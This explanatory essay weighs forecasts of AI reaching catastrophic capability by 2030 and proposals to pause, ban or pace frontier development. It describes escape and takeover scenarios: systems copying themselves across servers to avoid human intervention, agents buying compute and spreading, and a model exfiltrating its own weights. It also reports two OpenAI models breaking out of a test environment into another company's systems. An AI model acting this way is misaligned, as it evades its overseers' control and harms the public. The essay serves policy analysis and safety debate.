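# Could AI reach catastrophic capability by 2030, and should it be halted until shown to be safe?

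## What is claimed about 2030, and what a halt would mean

Since 2023 a growing number of researchers, politicians and company heads have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) may soon be able to cause a catastrophe. Some say this could happen as early as 2030, and want governments to be ready to halt such systems until developers show that the systems are safe. Others expect the technology to take much longer. Still others accept the early dates but would slow development without stopping it, or would continue because they fear that a rival country will build such systems first.

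### How developers make today's models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers build them in stages. In pretraining, they feed text into a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The network predicts missing words, and software grades the predictions and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next ones. After trillions of pieces of data, the model has learned a great deal about language and the world. Training takes enormous computing power, or compute. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the compute used in training has grown more than fourfold a year, while better algorithms let the same amount of compute achieve about three times as much as the year before. Multiplied together, these give a twelvefold yearly rise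 in "effective compute".

Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning. They give it problems with checkable answers, such as mathematical puzzles, have it write out its reasoning, and adjust its parameters to favour reasoning that reached the right answer. Human raters also score its replies for usefulness. Models trained this way can work on a problem for much longer before their errors pile up. Developers also add software that lets the models browse the web, run programs and use other tools. The result is an agent, an AI system that uses tools to take many steps towards a goal with little human direction.

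### Three thresholds

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, though definitions vary. Google (2025) requires AI to match humans at "most" cognitive tasks, whereas 80,000 Hours requires it to outperform them at almost all. Forecasters can therefore predict different years for AGI simply because they define it differently. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across almost all cognitive tasks.

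A catastrophic capability is an ability in an AI system that could cause mass death, the collapse of vital infrastructure or lasting loss of human control. AGI is defined by breadth, but a catastrophic capability can be narrow. For example, a model that could guide a small group through producing a pandemic pathogen would have such a capability even if it were useless at running a business. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, want outside auditors to check whether a model could make pandemic pathogens widely accessible.

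Hacking may be the dangerous ability most likely to arrive early, because reinforcement learning works best when software can check the result, and software can check whether a break-in succeeded. 80,000 Hours reports that by October 2026 AI had found software flaws that human experts had missed for decades and had run elaborate hacking operations against real companies, though it remained further from human level in most other fields. If AI became somewhat better at hacking, it could bring down infrastructure such as banks or power grids.

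Loss of control also does not require general intelligence. Bengio and colleagues describe systems that copy themselves across servers to avoid human intervention, and point out that computer worms, which have virtually no intelligence, have long spread and avoided detection. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports a warning about agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Such an agent would need to be good at only a few things.

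Some researchers place the danger at a higher level of capability. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for systems that match the top one per cent of skilled adults. They cite earlier work identifying this as the level at which many of the most severe risks are likely to emerge. They also distinguish misuse, in which a person directs the system to do damage, from misalignment, in which the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. An ability may do no harm without a malicious user or a misaligned system, so evidence about what models can do is not enough to establish how dangerous they are.

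### When, how dangerous, and what to do

Public debate tends to treat three questions as one: when such AI may arrive, how dangerous it would be, and what anyone should do about it. People who agree on one can disagree on another. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause", because China would not, and added that if China pulled ahead on AI "then nothing else matters". Bessent evidently considers the technology as important as the people who want a halt do, but he draws the opposite conclusion. Shah and colleagues think very powerful AI by 2030 is plausible and could do severe harm, and they respond with a programme of safety engineering.

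Someone can also doubt the early dates and still want the power to halt AI development. Bengio and colleagues wrote that highly powerful general AI might come "within the current decade or the next", and they designed their policy for that wide window. Strict requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached certain milestones and would relax if progress slowed. A developer could easily show that a system was safe if it could do little. A mistake about the date would therefore do less harm, though a milestone in the wrong place would still hold up harmless work or let dangerous work through.

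### What would stop, and what would end the stop

A government could stop an AI system while the developer trains it, while staff use it inside the company, or when the company releases it to the public. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains why AI, unlike most products, may cause harm before it is released. A thief could steal the weights of a model that only employees use, or the developers could misuse it. A powerful enough model might copy its own weights out of the company's computers, even before its training was complete, or speed up AI research beyond the point where people could follow it. In the summer of 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. One was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule that covered only release would not have applied to it.

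A policy of readiness to halt would not stop any AI work today. Bengio and colleagues want governments to build the capacity now to halt the "development and deployment" of AI systems "in response to worrying capabilities". A halt would cover training as well as use and would last until adequate protections are ready. The burden of proof would fall on the developer, who would have to present a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bengio and colleagues put the burden on the developer because tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot rule one out. A model that fails at something in one test may manage it in a slightly different setting, and governments may lack the expertise to check for themselves.

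Hastings-Woodhouse applies the idea to an imagined AGI project under US government control. The project would fix its danger thresholds in advance, technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause, and each new stage of development would require a safety case. OpenAI has made a similar promise, pledging to pause development at the "critical" level of its own risk scale until it can build better controls, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Such a pledge is of little use if the developer alone decides whether the threshold has been reached. After the summer's break-in, several outside experts thought OpenAI might have crossed that line, and the company did not confirm whether it had.

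*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called for an immediate pause that did not depend on a trigger. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The pause would have covered only training, so existing models could stay in use and on sale, and research to make them safer and more accurate could continue. The signatories wanted the laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make systems that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They did not spell out what should happen if six months passed before anyone had met that very high standard.

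A ban on superintelligence would forbid developing systems that do not yet exist, including training them and using them internally, but would not affect today's products. Under the October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, the ban would last until there is both broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support, with no date set for either. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed that this was not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023.

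A ban on a level of AI capability is hard to apply because nobody can tell beforehand which training run will reach it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore proposes conservative limits, well below the suspected danger. In practice, a ban on superintelligence would thus limit much more ordinary training runs. The paper also warns against capping compute alone. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year, so a fixed cap would permit steadily more capable systems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) goes further and recommends a global halt on frontier development and deployment that might last decades. It acknowledges that the political will for this does not exist, and recommends that governments first build an "Off Switch", the means to monitor frontier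 development and restrict it if necessary. For now, this position is close to that of people who ask only for readiness.

Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, while training, internal use and release continue. One way to do this, described in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, is to tell companies how to divide their compute. To use invented figures, a company required to use 60 per cent for serving customers and 20 per cent for safety research would have 20 per cent left for making its models more capable. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that raising the customers' share to 100 per cent would turn the rule into a pause on frontier progress. Under this design, pacing and halting therefore differ only in degree. Pacing also has no obvious end point, since the reason for it lasts as long as capabilities threaten to outrun safety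 work.

### From the 2023 letter to the calls of September 2026

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a six-month pause on 22 March 2023, about a week after the release of GPT-4. The letter has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but the laboratories kept training stronger models. In a paper published in its final form in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio and colleagues proposed a power to halt development that would depend on what the systems could do, instead of a pause of fixed length.

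In April 2025, Shah and colleagues wrote that they were "highly uncertain" about timelines but found it plausible that developers would build powerful AI systems by 2030. This is the claim about 2030 that advocates of early preparation can most readily cite, because it came from inside a leading developer. The level they had in mind was "Exceptional AGI", a system that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, which is far above the ordinary person. They attached no probability of their own to the date, so their claim was not a forecast.

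Shah and colleagues base their argument partly on how widely existing forecasts vary. One model from 2022 gave a 15 per cent chance of AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution by 2030, and even odds by 2040. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. Shah and colleagues admit that AI forecasters have an "underwhelming track record". They chose 2030 because they could make informed estimates of growth in compute, data and algorithms only about five years ahead. This supports taking 2030 seriously as a planning date, but falls well short of showing that it is the likely one. The paper predates the advances of 2026. By June of that year, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was saying that AGI was "only a few years out".

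The superintelligence statement followed on 22 October 2025. Its backers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, argued that humanity should be able to slow or pause frontier AI development while alignment research and social institutions catch up, Scientific American reported. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, though they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

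Anca Dragan, the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, signed that request and co-wrote both the *Science* paper and the DeepMind paper. Evidently, one person can support readiness to halt and tools for pacing while also finding the 2030 timeline plausible.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow capability development now, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed within hours (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). President Trump responded that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*).

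### The main positions

Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors argue that AI with catastrophic capabilities may come this decade or next, and that governments should be ready to halt it until protections exist. The Future of Life Institute and the signatories of its 2025 statement, including Hinton, want superintelligence banned until scientists and the public are satisfied. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expect, as a group, a longer wait. 80,000 Hours expects a somewhat longer wait too, since it considers the company heads too optimistic, but it puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above one half. Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis favour slowing down without stopping completely. Bessent and the Trump administration want the United States to press ahead because, they argue, China will not wait.

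## The case that dangerous capabilities could arrive by 2030

In *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which 80,000 Hours published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026, Benjamin Todd argues that AGI could arrive within a few years if present trends merely continue. Todd examines how long developers can keep increasing the main inputs to their models, compute and research, and what the models will be able to do by then. Todd is not an expert and takes most of the numbers from specialists, especially Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power, chips and money behind AI.

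### Larger training runs

AI models have improved fairly steadily across many tests with each tenfold increase in training compute. Researchers call this a scaling law, though it is only a pattern in the data. OpenAI, for instance, trained an improved version of a coding model with 100,000 times more compute, and as the compute grew, the model solved harder problems that were absent from its training data.

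Todd extrapolates from the twelvefold yearly growth in effective compute, which combines fourfold growth in training compute with threefold gains from better algorithms. Todd expects that by about 2028 a developer could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. Twelvefold yearly growth from GPT-4's release in March 2023 would reach that figure in April 2028. The increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was the same size, and GPT-2, a 2019 model, could barely keep to one subject for two paragraphs.

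The hardware half of this calculation is well supported. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in frontier training compute at fivefold a year since 2020, and a longer Epoch AI series gives 4.4-fold a year since 2010, so Todd's figure is slightly low. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4's. Grok 4 came out 28 months after GPT-4, and fourfold annual growth over that period also gives a factor of 25. Developers could also afford the 2028 run. GPT-4's final training run probably used about $40 million of compute, and Todd estimates that the 2028 run would cost about $6 billion. Epoch AI finds that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, which would put the cost at about $21 billion, but frontier AI companies already take in about $100 billion a year.

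The software half is much less certain. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year, which is close to Todd's threefold figure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also reaches about threefold, by taking the fall in AI prices and removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. But the eight-month estimate has a 95 per cent confidence interval of five to fourteen months, and small differences compound. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviews the published estimates and finds error bars from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's own best guess, which includes gains in the later stages of training, is tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

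Multiplying the two rates is also questionable, because they may not be independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in very small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. Some of the apparent progress from new inventions may therefore come from using a few inventions at larger scale. Ho reads the paper as implying progress of 2.23-fold a year for training runs about 5,000 times smaller than Grok 4's, and even that figure is extrapolated from experiments at least 100,000 times smaller than those runs. The rate at the frontier could be different. If developers stopped adding compute, their software gains would probably shrink too.

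The table shows what these estimates imply over five years if training compute also grows fourfold a year.

| Estimate of software progress | Gain per year | Software gain over five years | Gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, slow end of range | 1.8-fold | 20-fold | 20,000-fold |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, for runs far below the frontier | 2.23-fold | 55-fold | 56,000-fold |
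| 80,000 Hours | 3-fold | 243-fold | 250,000-fold |
| Epoch AI, fast end of range | 5.3-fold | 4,100-fold | 4.2 million-fold |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 100,000-fold | 100 million-fold |

Todd's 300,000 is near the middle of a very wide range. Even the lowest row shows a large increase, but nobody knows how much a given increase will improve AI's abilities.

Todd also notes that developers have been scaling up pretraining more slowly because they found better uses for the compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointed many people. OpenAI then built GPT-5 by putting more reinforcement learning into a smaller model, and used less training compute than for GPT-4.5. The 300,000-fold figure therefore describes a model that a developer could train by 2028, but developers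 may well spend the compute differently. The leap from GPT-2 to GPT-4 came mainly from pretraining, so it is a poor guide to what the same total compute would achieve when developers divide it among several methods.

Pretraining still works. Anthropic's Mythos, which appeared in 2026, may have had about five times as many parameters as its predecessor. According to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Anthropic's models made about six months of progress in three months with Mythos, then returned to their earlier pace. Wiblin expects similar jumps every year or two, whenever companies have enough new chips for a bigger training run.

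Data may limit those jumps. Vladimir Nesov's *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that the largest pretraining run will grow 15-fold between 2026 and 2028, which agrees with Todd's fourfold a year. But Nesov expects that by then developers will have less than a quarter of the text they would ideally use. He puts the gain in effective compute at perhaps 20-fold, while Todd's twelvefold a year would give 144-fold over the same two years. Nesov leaves out sudden algorithmic advances, which could close some of the gap.

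### Reasoning, longer thinking and agents

Much of the compute that might have gone into pretraining went into reinforcement learning instead. Before 2023, reinforcement learning did not work for long problems, because models made so many mistakes that they rarely reached a right answer, which left developers with little to reward. OpenAI overcame this in 2024 with o1, which scored 70 per cent on a set of difficult science questions. That was about as well as people with doctorates in the relevant fields, while GPT-4 had done little better than chance. On some tests, reasoning models were as big an advance as the transformer, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

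Reinforcement learning also eases the shortage of data. A developer can give a model 100,000 mathematical problems, keep only the answers that software has confirmed, and train the next model on those. The next model can solve harder problems, and its confirmed answers provide better data for the model after it. Todd therefore expects superhuman mathematics, coding and hacking within a couple of years. Todd's forecasts have so far been too cautious. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. By September 2026 AI had already reached the top of the scale.

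Part of this speed-up cannot be repeated. In 2024 reinforcement learning used a tiny share of training compute, so developers could increase it many times over without adding computing capacity. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on this compute for its R1 model. Reinforcement learning now uses most of the training compute at leading companies and can grow only as fast as the total. The leading score on Epoch AI's index, which combines dozens of tests, has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. The faster pace has lasted two years, but projecting it to 2030 assumes that something else will replace the one-off gain.

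Developers can also let a finished model think for longer. GPT-4o could reason usefully for the equivalent of about a minute, and o1 for about an hour. The OpenAI models that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in September 2026 wrote more than 100 billion tokens, or fragments of words, which Todd equates to about a thousand years of human thought. Todd estimates that paying 100,000 times the usual price could get answers that would otherwise need a model from two years later. A rich company or government could therefore have a dangerous capability well before it became cheap. Developers can then train a new model to give the expensive answers immediately, let that model think for longer, and repeat the process. DeepMind used essentially this method to make AlphaZero superhuman at the board game Go within a couple of days.

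An agent makes a plan, uses its tools, records what happened and revises the plan until it finishes, so its success depends on how reliably it performs each step. If it gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it has a 12 per cent chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake. At 99 per cent, the chance is 82 per cent. For a job of 100 steps, 99 per cent reliability gives a 37 per cent chance of success, and 99.9 per cent gives 90 per cent. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so these figures are only a guide, but they show how a modest improvement in reliability can make a useless agent useful.

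Something like this happened with coding agents in the winter of 2025–26, when many programmers abruptly changed their minds about them. Wiblin could find no progress on the obstacles sceptics had named, such as models' inability to keep learning after training. The agents seem to have improved through more compute and reinforcement learning alone. Since 2024 the length of software tasks that agents can complete has doubled about every four months. If that continues, they would reach month-long tasks in 2028. Agents are still less dependable at ordinary work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six leading models on tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (*Our latest work*).

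Todd also expects at least one new driver by 2030. When pretraining seemed to falter in 2024, reasoning models took over, and Todd counts a new driver every year or two, with deeper advances such as the transformer about once a decade. When researchers notice that a method is yielding smaller gains, they look for another. Models still need far more data than people do to learn something and cannot continually update what they know, and researchers are now working on both weaknesses. The record of new drivers is encouraging but short, and people tend to name a driver only after it has succeeded. Researchers also found all these methods while compute and staff were growing very quickly, so the record is weak evidence of how often they would find new ones if that growth slowed.

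### What the growth in revenue adds

Todd checks the forecast against AI revenue. Frontier AI now brings in about $100 billion a year, based on annualized recent sales. Todd guesses that AI bringing in $10 trillion a year, a little under a tenth of the world economy, would be close to AGI, because it would have to do much of the world's office work. Revenue would have to grow a hundredfold to reach that level. If it tripled each year, that would take 4.2 years, until late 2030. At 5.5-fold annual growth, the rate Todd gives for 2026 so far, it would take 2.7 years, until mid-2029. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, it would take 6.6 years, until 2033.

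According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Growth may already be slowing, since revenue nearly doubled in the first three months and then took about four months to double again, though the dates and figures are imprecise. You and Bye calculate that threefold yearly growth would make frontier AI as large as today's world economy in about six years. They do not regard this as a forecast, and conclude that either growth will slow before then or AI will have transformed the economy. Todd's slower calculation depends on the trend lasting for more than four of those six years.

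Revenue has some merits as a measure of ability. Developers can train models to do well on tests, but customers are unlikely to keep paying for something that does not work. Anthropic is not winning sales by charging less than what it costs to run its models, since Wiblin reports that its gross margin on running them rose from 38 per cent to over 70 per cent in the year to May 2026. *The Price of Progress* found that prices for a given level of performance have fallen five- to tenfold a year, so the amount of work that customers buy has probably grown even faster than their spending.

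However, revenue also rises when more people start using existing models. You and Bye expect it would keep growing for a while even if the models stopped improving tomorrow. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) tries to relate revenue to capability, and finds that the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index. At 14 points a year, that implies more than eightfold growth a year, much faster than the industry as a whole has grown over the past few years. One likely reason is that Anthropic was overtaking OpenAI. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its calculation omits profit margins and the share of compute that companies devote to customers.

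Revenue is a weak guide to dangerous capabilities. A developer earns nothing from a model it judges too dangerous to sell, and an ability to shut down power grids could be catastrophic even if it never made much money.

### Why the years around 2030 matter

Todd argues that money, chips, power and research staff cannot keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. By then, either AI will generate enough revenue and do enough of its own research to sustain its progress, or progress will slow.

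Leading AI companies have so far increased their compute partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share will go from 20 to 80 per cent in less than five years. The computing power of newly sold chips is growing only 2.5-fold a year, and if the world total slowed to that rate, the two companies would reach 80 per cent in about three years. After that, their compute could not grow much faster than the industry's. For it to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

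Chip production may be the hardest limit to raise. Chipmakers print their most advanced circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated the machines' capacity in a March 2026 interview. The chips for one gigawatt of data centres need about 2 million passes through these machines. One machine makes about 75 passes an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time, which gives roughly 590,000 passes a year, so three and a half machines can supply about one gigawatt a year. ASML makes about 70 machines a year and might reach a little over 100 by the end of the decade. The 700 or so machines in use by then could produce chips for 200 gigawatts a year if they made nothing else. That leaves plenty of room for growth before 2030, since OpenAI had only 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Growth becomes difficult once most of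 the existing machines are used for AI chips. Todd calculates that from 2029 the supply of ASML machines might limit growth in chip production to 20 per cent a year. With chips improving by 30 per cent a year, compute would then grow by about 50 per cent a year instead of three- to fivefold.

AI companies would have strong reasons to pay for faster expansion, because three and a half of the machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre they supply costs about $50 billion. But the makers of the lenses and light sources need years to expand, and Patel reports that they have not tried to do so on a large scale.

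Electricity looks easier to obtain. Todd expects AI chips to use at least 4 per cent of US electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold increase would bring that to 40 per cent or more. But power is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the present price for it. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, but this source of growth may run out after 2027.

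Large projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. The companies' budgets show little sign of a slowdown so far. OpenAI's compute spending was growing 2.2-fold a year at the time of that estimate, and by November 2026 it was growing threefold and Anthropic's fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

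The number of researchers also limits progress. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and other companies expanded quickly too. Because each discovery makes the next one harder, the field needs more and more people to keep up its pace. Todd thinks the supply of talent can last until the end of the decade.

By a rough calculation, effective compute growing twelvefold a year would rise 144-fold in two years. If compute grew by only 50 per cent a year while software still improved threefold, the same gain would take 3.3 years. If software progress also fell to 50 per cent a year, it would take about six. These figures fall within Todd's own estimates of three to five years and five to seven years. Under either assumption, progress would continue after 2030, but more slowly.

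This supports a high rate of change before 2030, but by itself it is little help in estimating how probable AGI is by then. Suppose AGI will arrive at some unknown level of effective compute, and each further tenfold increase is equally likely to reach it. Four more years of twelvefold growth would bring slightly more than four such increases. If the threshold lies within the next six, the chance of crossing it in those four years is about 70 per cent. If it could lie anywhere within the next twenty, the chance is about 20 per cent. In both cases the yearly chance is highest now and will fall once limits on chips and staff slow growth. How large the chance is depends on how far away AGI is, which we have to judge from what the models can already do.

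Todd gives about 40 per cent to AI with transformative effects arriving in the next few years, 30 per cent to its arriving later but before 2036, and 30 per cent to other outcomes, including a much longer wait. Todd adds that these numbers can easily move by 25 percentage points from day to day, and that they assume no major pause. Todd concludes that there is a serious case for AGI by 2030, that a probability below 10 per cent would be overconfident, and that AGI by 2035 is more likely than not. On these estimates, AGI by 2030 is still somewhat less likely than not.

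### From AGI to catastrophic capability

AGI could do the intellectual work of a weapons scientist or a military planner about as well as a person, but that alone does not show it could cause a catastrophe. Todd mentions new weapons of mass destruction, a small group seizing political and economic power, and millions of agents taking control of infrastructure with the help of robots. A weapon requires materials and laboratory work as well as a design. A small group could seize power only if it controlled the best systems and nobody else had comparable ones. Agents could take over infrastructure only if they acted against their operators or someone ordered them to do it, and if the defenders, who would also have AI, failed to stop them.

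A catastrophic capability in one narrow field could also arrive before AGI, most plausibly in hacking, where reinforcement learning works well. This argument assumes that better hacking would bring down whole systems faster than defenders could repair them, which is doubtful. The argument is weaker for biology, because many answers come only from slow laboratory experiments.

Cheaper training could then spread a dangerous capability beyond the company that first developed it. Ho suggests that novices might be able to afford to train their own models soon after frontier models can help them make biological weapons. If software improved threefold and chips gave 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year, a training run that cost $6 billion in 2028 would cost about $3 million in 2033. The price would probably fall more slowly, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found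 much slower progress in small training runs than earlier work had assumed, and novices could afford only small runs.

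## The case that they will take longer

Few people who expect a longer wait deny that models are improving quickly. Some doubt that better models will soon change the economy or society. Others doubt that today's training methods will produce AI that can do everything people can. Events in 2026 have tested both doubts, and one well-known doubter has changed their mind.

### AI as a normal technology

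Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. In their account, researchers invent AI methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organisations then adopt the products. They argue that adoption goes only as fast as organisations can change how they work and regulators can change their rules.

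In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of the effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but the drugs will still need years of clinical trials. They want people to ask how trials could become faster, perhaps through computer simulation, and not just point out the delay.

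Software engineering offers an early test, because programmers took up AI agents sooner than most. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job. The rest is working out what customers need, then testing, installing and maintaining the product. On that estimate, an agent that made coding ten times faster would make the whole job only 1.4 times faster, if it helped with nothing else. Narayanan also recalls that about a decade ago Geoffrey Hinton predicted radiologists would be almost extinct within five years. The number of radiologists has instead grown, even though they have taken up AI enthusiastically.

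The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will be capable enough to make these limits irrelevant. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but argues that this doesn't show they will stay gradual.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main forecast but now attach an explicit condition to it. In 2025 they rejected the idea of a sudden takeoff. By July 2026 Narayanan was defending their framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues now plan regular tests to give early warning of such a break.

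It is also a forecast about effects, so it doesn't settle when a dangerous capability will exist. Narayanan even agrees, in one sense, with people who say AGI is already here, because he thinks today's models could transform the economy over the next couple of decades without getting any better.

### Work that is hard to check

Reinforcement learning depends on checkable answers, but much valuable work, such as choosing a legal strategy or a research topic, has no answer that anyone can check quickly. Models will therefore improve slowly at such work, which will delay AGI however good they become at mathematics. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and on open-ended tasks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of open-ended research in which the best AI attempt achieved 15 per cent of the gain from a method that human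 researchers had invented.

Narayanan regards creativity as the extreme case, because nobody knows how to test for it. In July Narayanan thought language models were nowhere close to the sudden insights that connect distant fields, with a few possible exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. Two months later OpenAI's models solved a Millennium Prize problem. This weakens the claim about creativity but fits the argument about checking, because software can check a proof.

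Poor reliability also limits how useful models are at work. A model that scores 70 per cent on a test might always succeed at the same seven tasks in ten, and a company could safely hand those over to it. But if the model might fail unpredictably at any of the ten, someone has to check everything it does. Narayanan and colleagues measured both accuracy and reliability in models released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

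People with short timelines answer that software can check much of the work that matters most for danger, including whether a break-in succeeded and whether a new training program runs faster than the old one. Narayanan accepts that AI might soon make itself much faster and cheaper in this way. Unreliability also hinders attackers less than it hinders businesses, because an attacker who can try a thousand times may need to succeed only once. The difficulty of checking work is therefore a good reason to expect AGI later than the mathematical results alone would suggest, but not to expect dangerous hacking later.

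### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argued in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that models cannot take over whole jobs because they cannot yet learn on the job as people do. He described a dinner at which a biologist mentioned having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel objected that nobody will build a separate training programme for the way each laboratory prepares its slides and for every other small task. People are valuable because they can pick up such things from a little instruction, and most jobs require them to do so many times a day. Patel expected human-level learning on the job to take another 5 to 10 years, and AGI to arrive "in the next decade or two".

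Patel saw support for this in AI companies' spending on practice environments, where models learned to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. That spending would be a waste if the models were about to start learning on the job by themselves.

This argument conflicts with the one about slow adoption. Patel called adoption lag "cope", an excuse for the models' lack of ability. He argued that companies routinely hire skilled immigrants and soon put them to work, and that an AI with the same abilities should be even easier to bring in because it could read all of a company's files in minutes. If Patel is right, slow adoption today is a sign of weak models, and adoption could speed up abruptly once they improve. Narayanan's position is partly compatible with this, because people deploying AI cite reliability as a concern more often than anything else.

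The usual reply is that developers only need to automate AI research, because the automated researchers will work out how to make models learn. In December 2025 Patel found this very implausible, because the automated researchers would themselves lack learning abilities that children have. Eleven months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) accepted much of the reply and expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. By 2030 it would then be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Earlier in 2026 Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

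Patel changed the forecast after watching AI's progress in fields where results can be checked and considering what it implied for AI research. But Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still holds that today's models are less productive at work because they lack basic learning abilities. The main question is therefore whether a system that learns poorly can invent one that learns well. Someone who thinks it can may agree with everything Patel wrote about the biologist's slides and still expect superintelligence by 2030.

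Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, remains more sceptical. In a debate published on 27 November 2026, which Patel (2026) introduces in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20 per cent. By this Erdil meant rapid self-improvement that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is probably a little sooner than the several decades Erdil argued for in 2025. Erdil's opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put the chance of an explosion before 2029 above 50 per cent. They agreed that this difference was not huge and that society needs a workable plan at either figure. A person can therefore expect full automation to take until 2040 and still think the next two years are dangerous.

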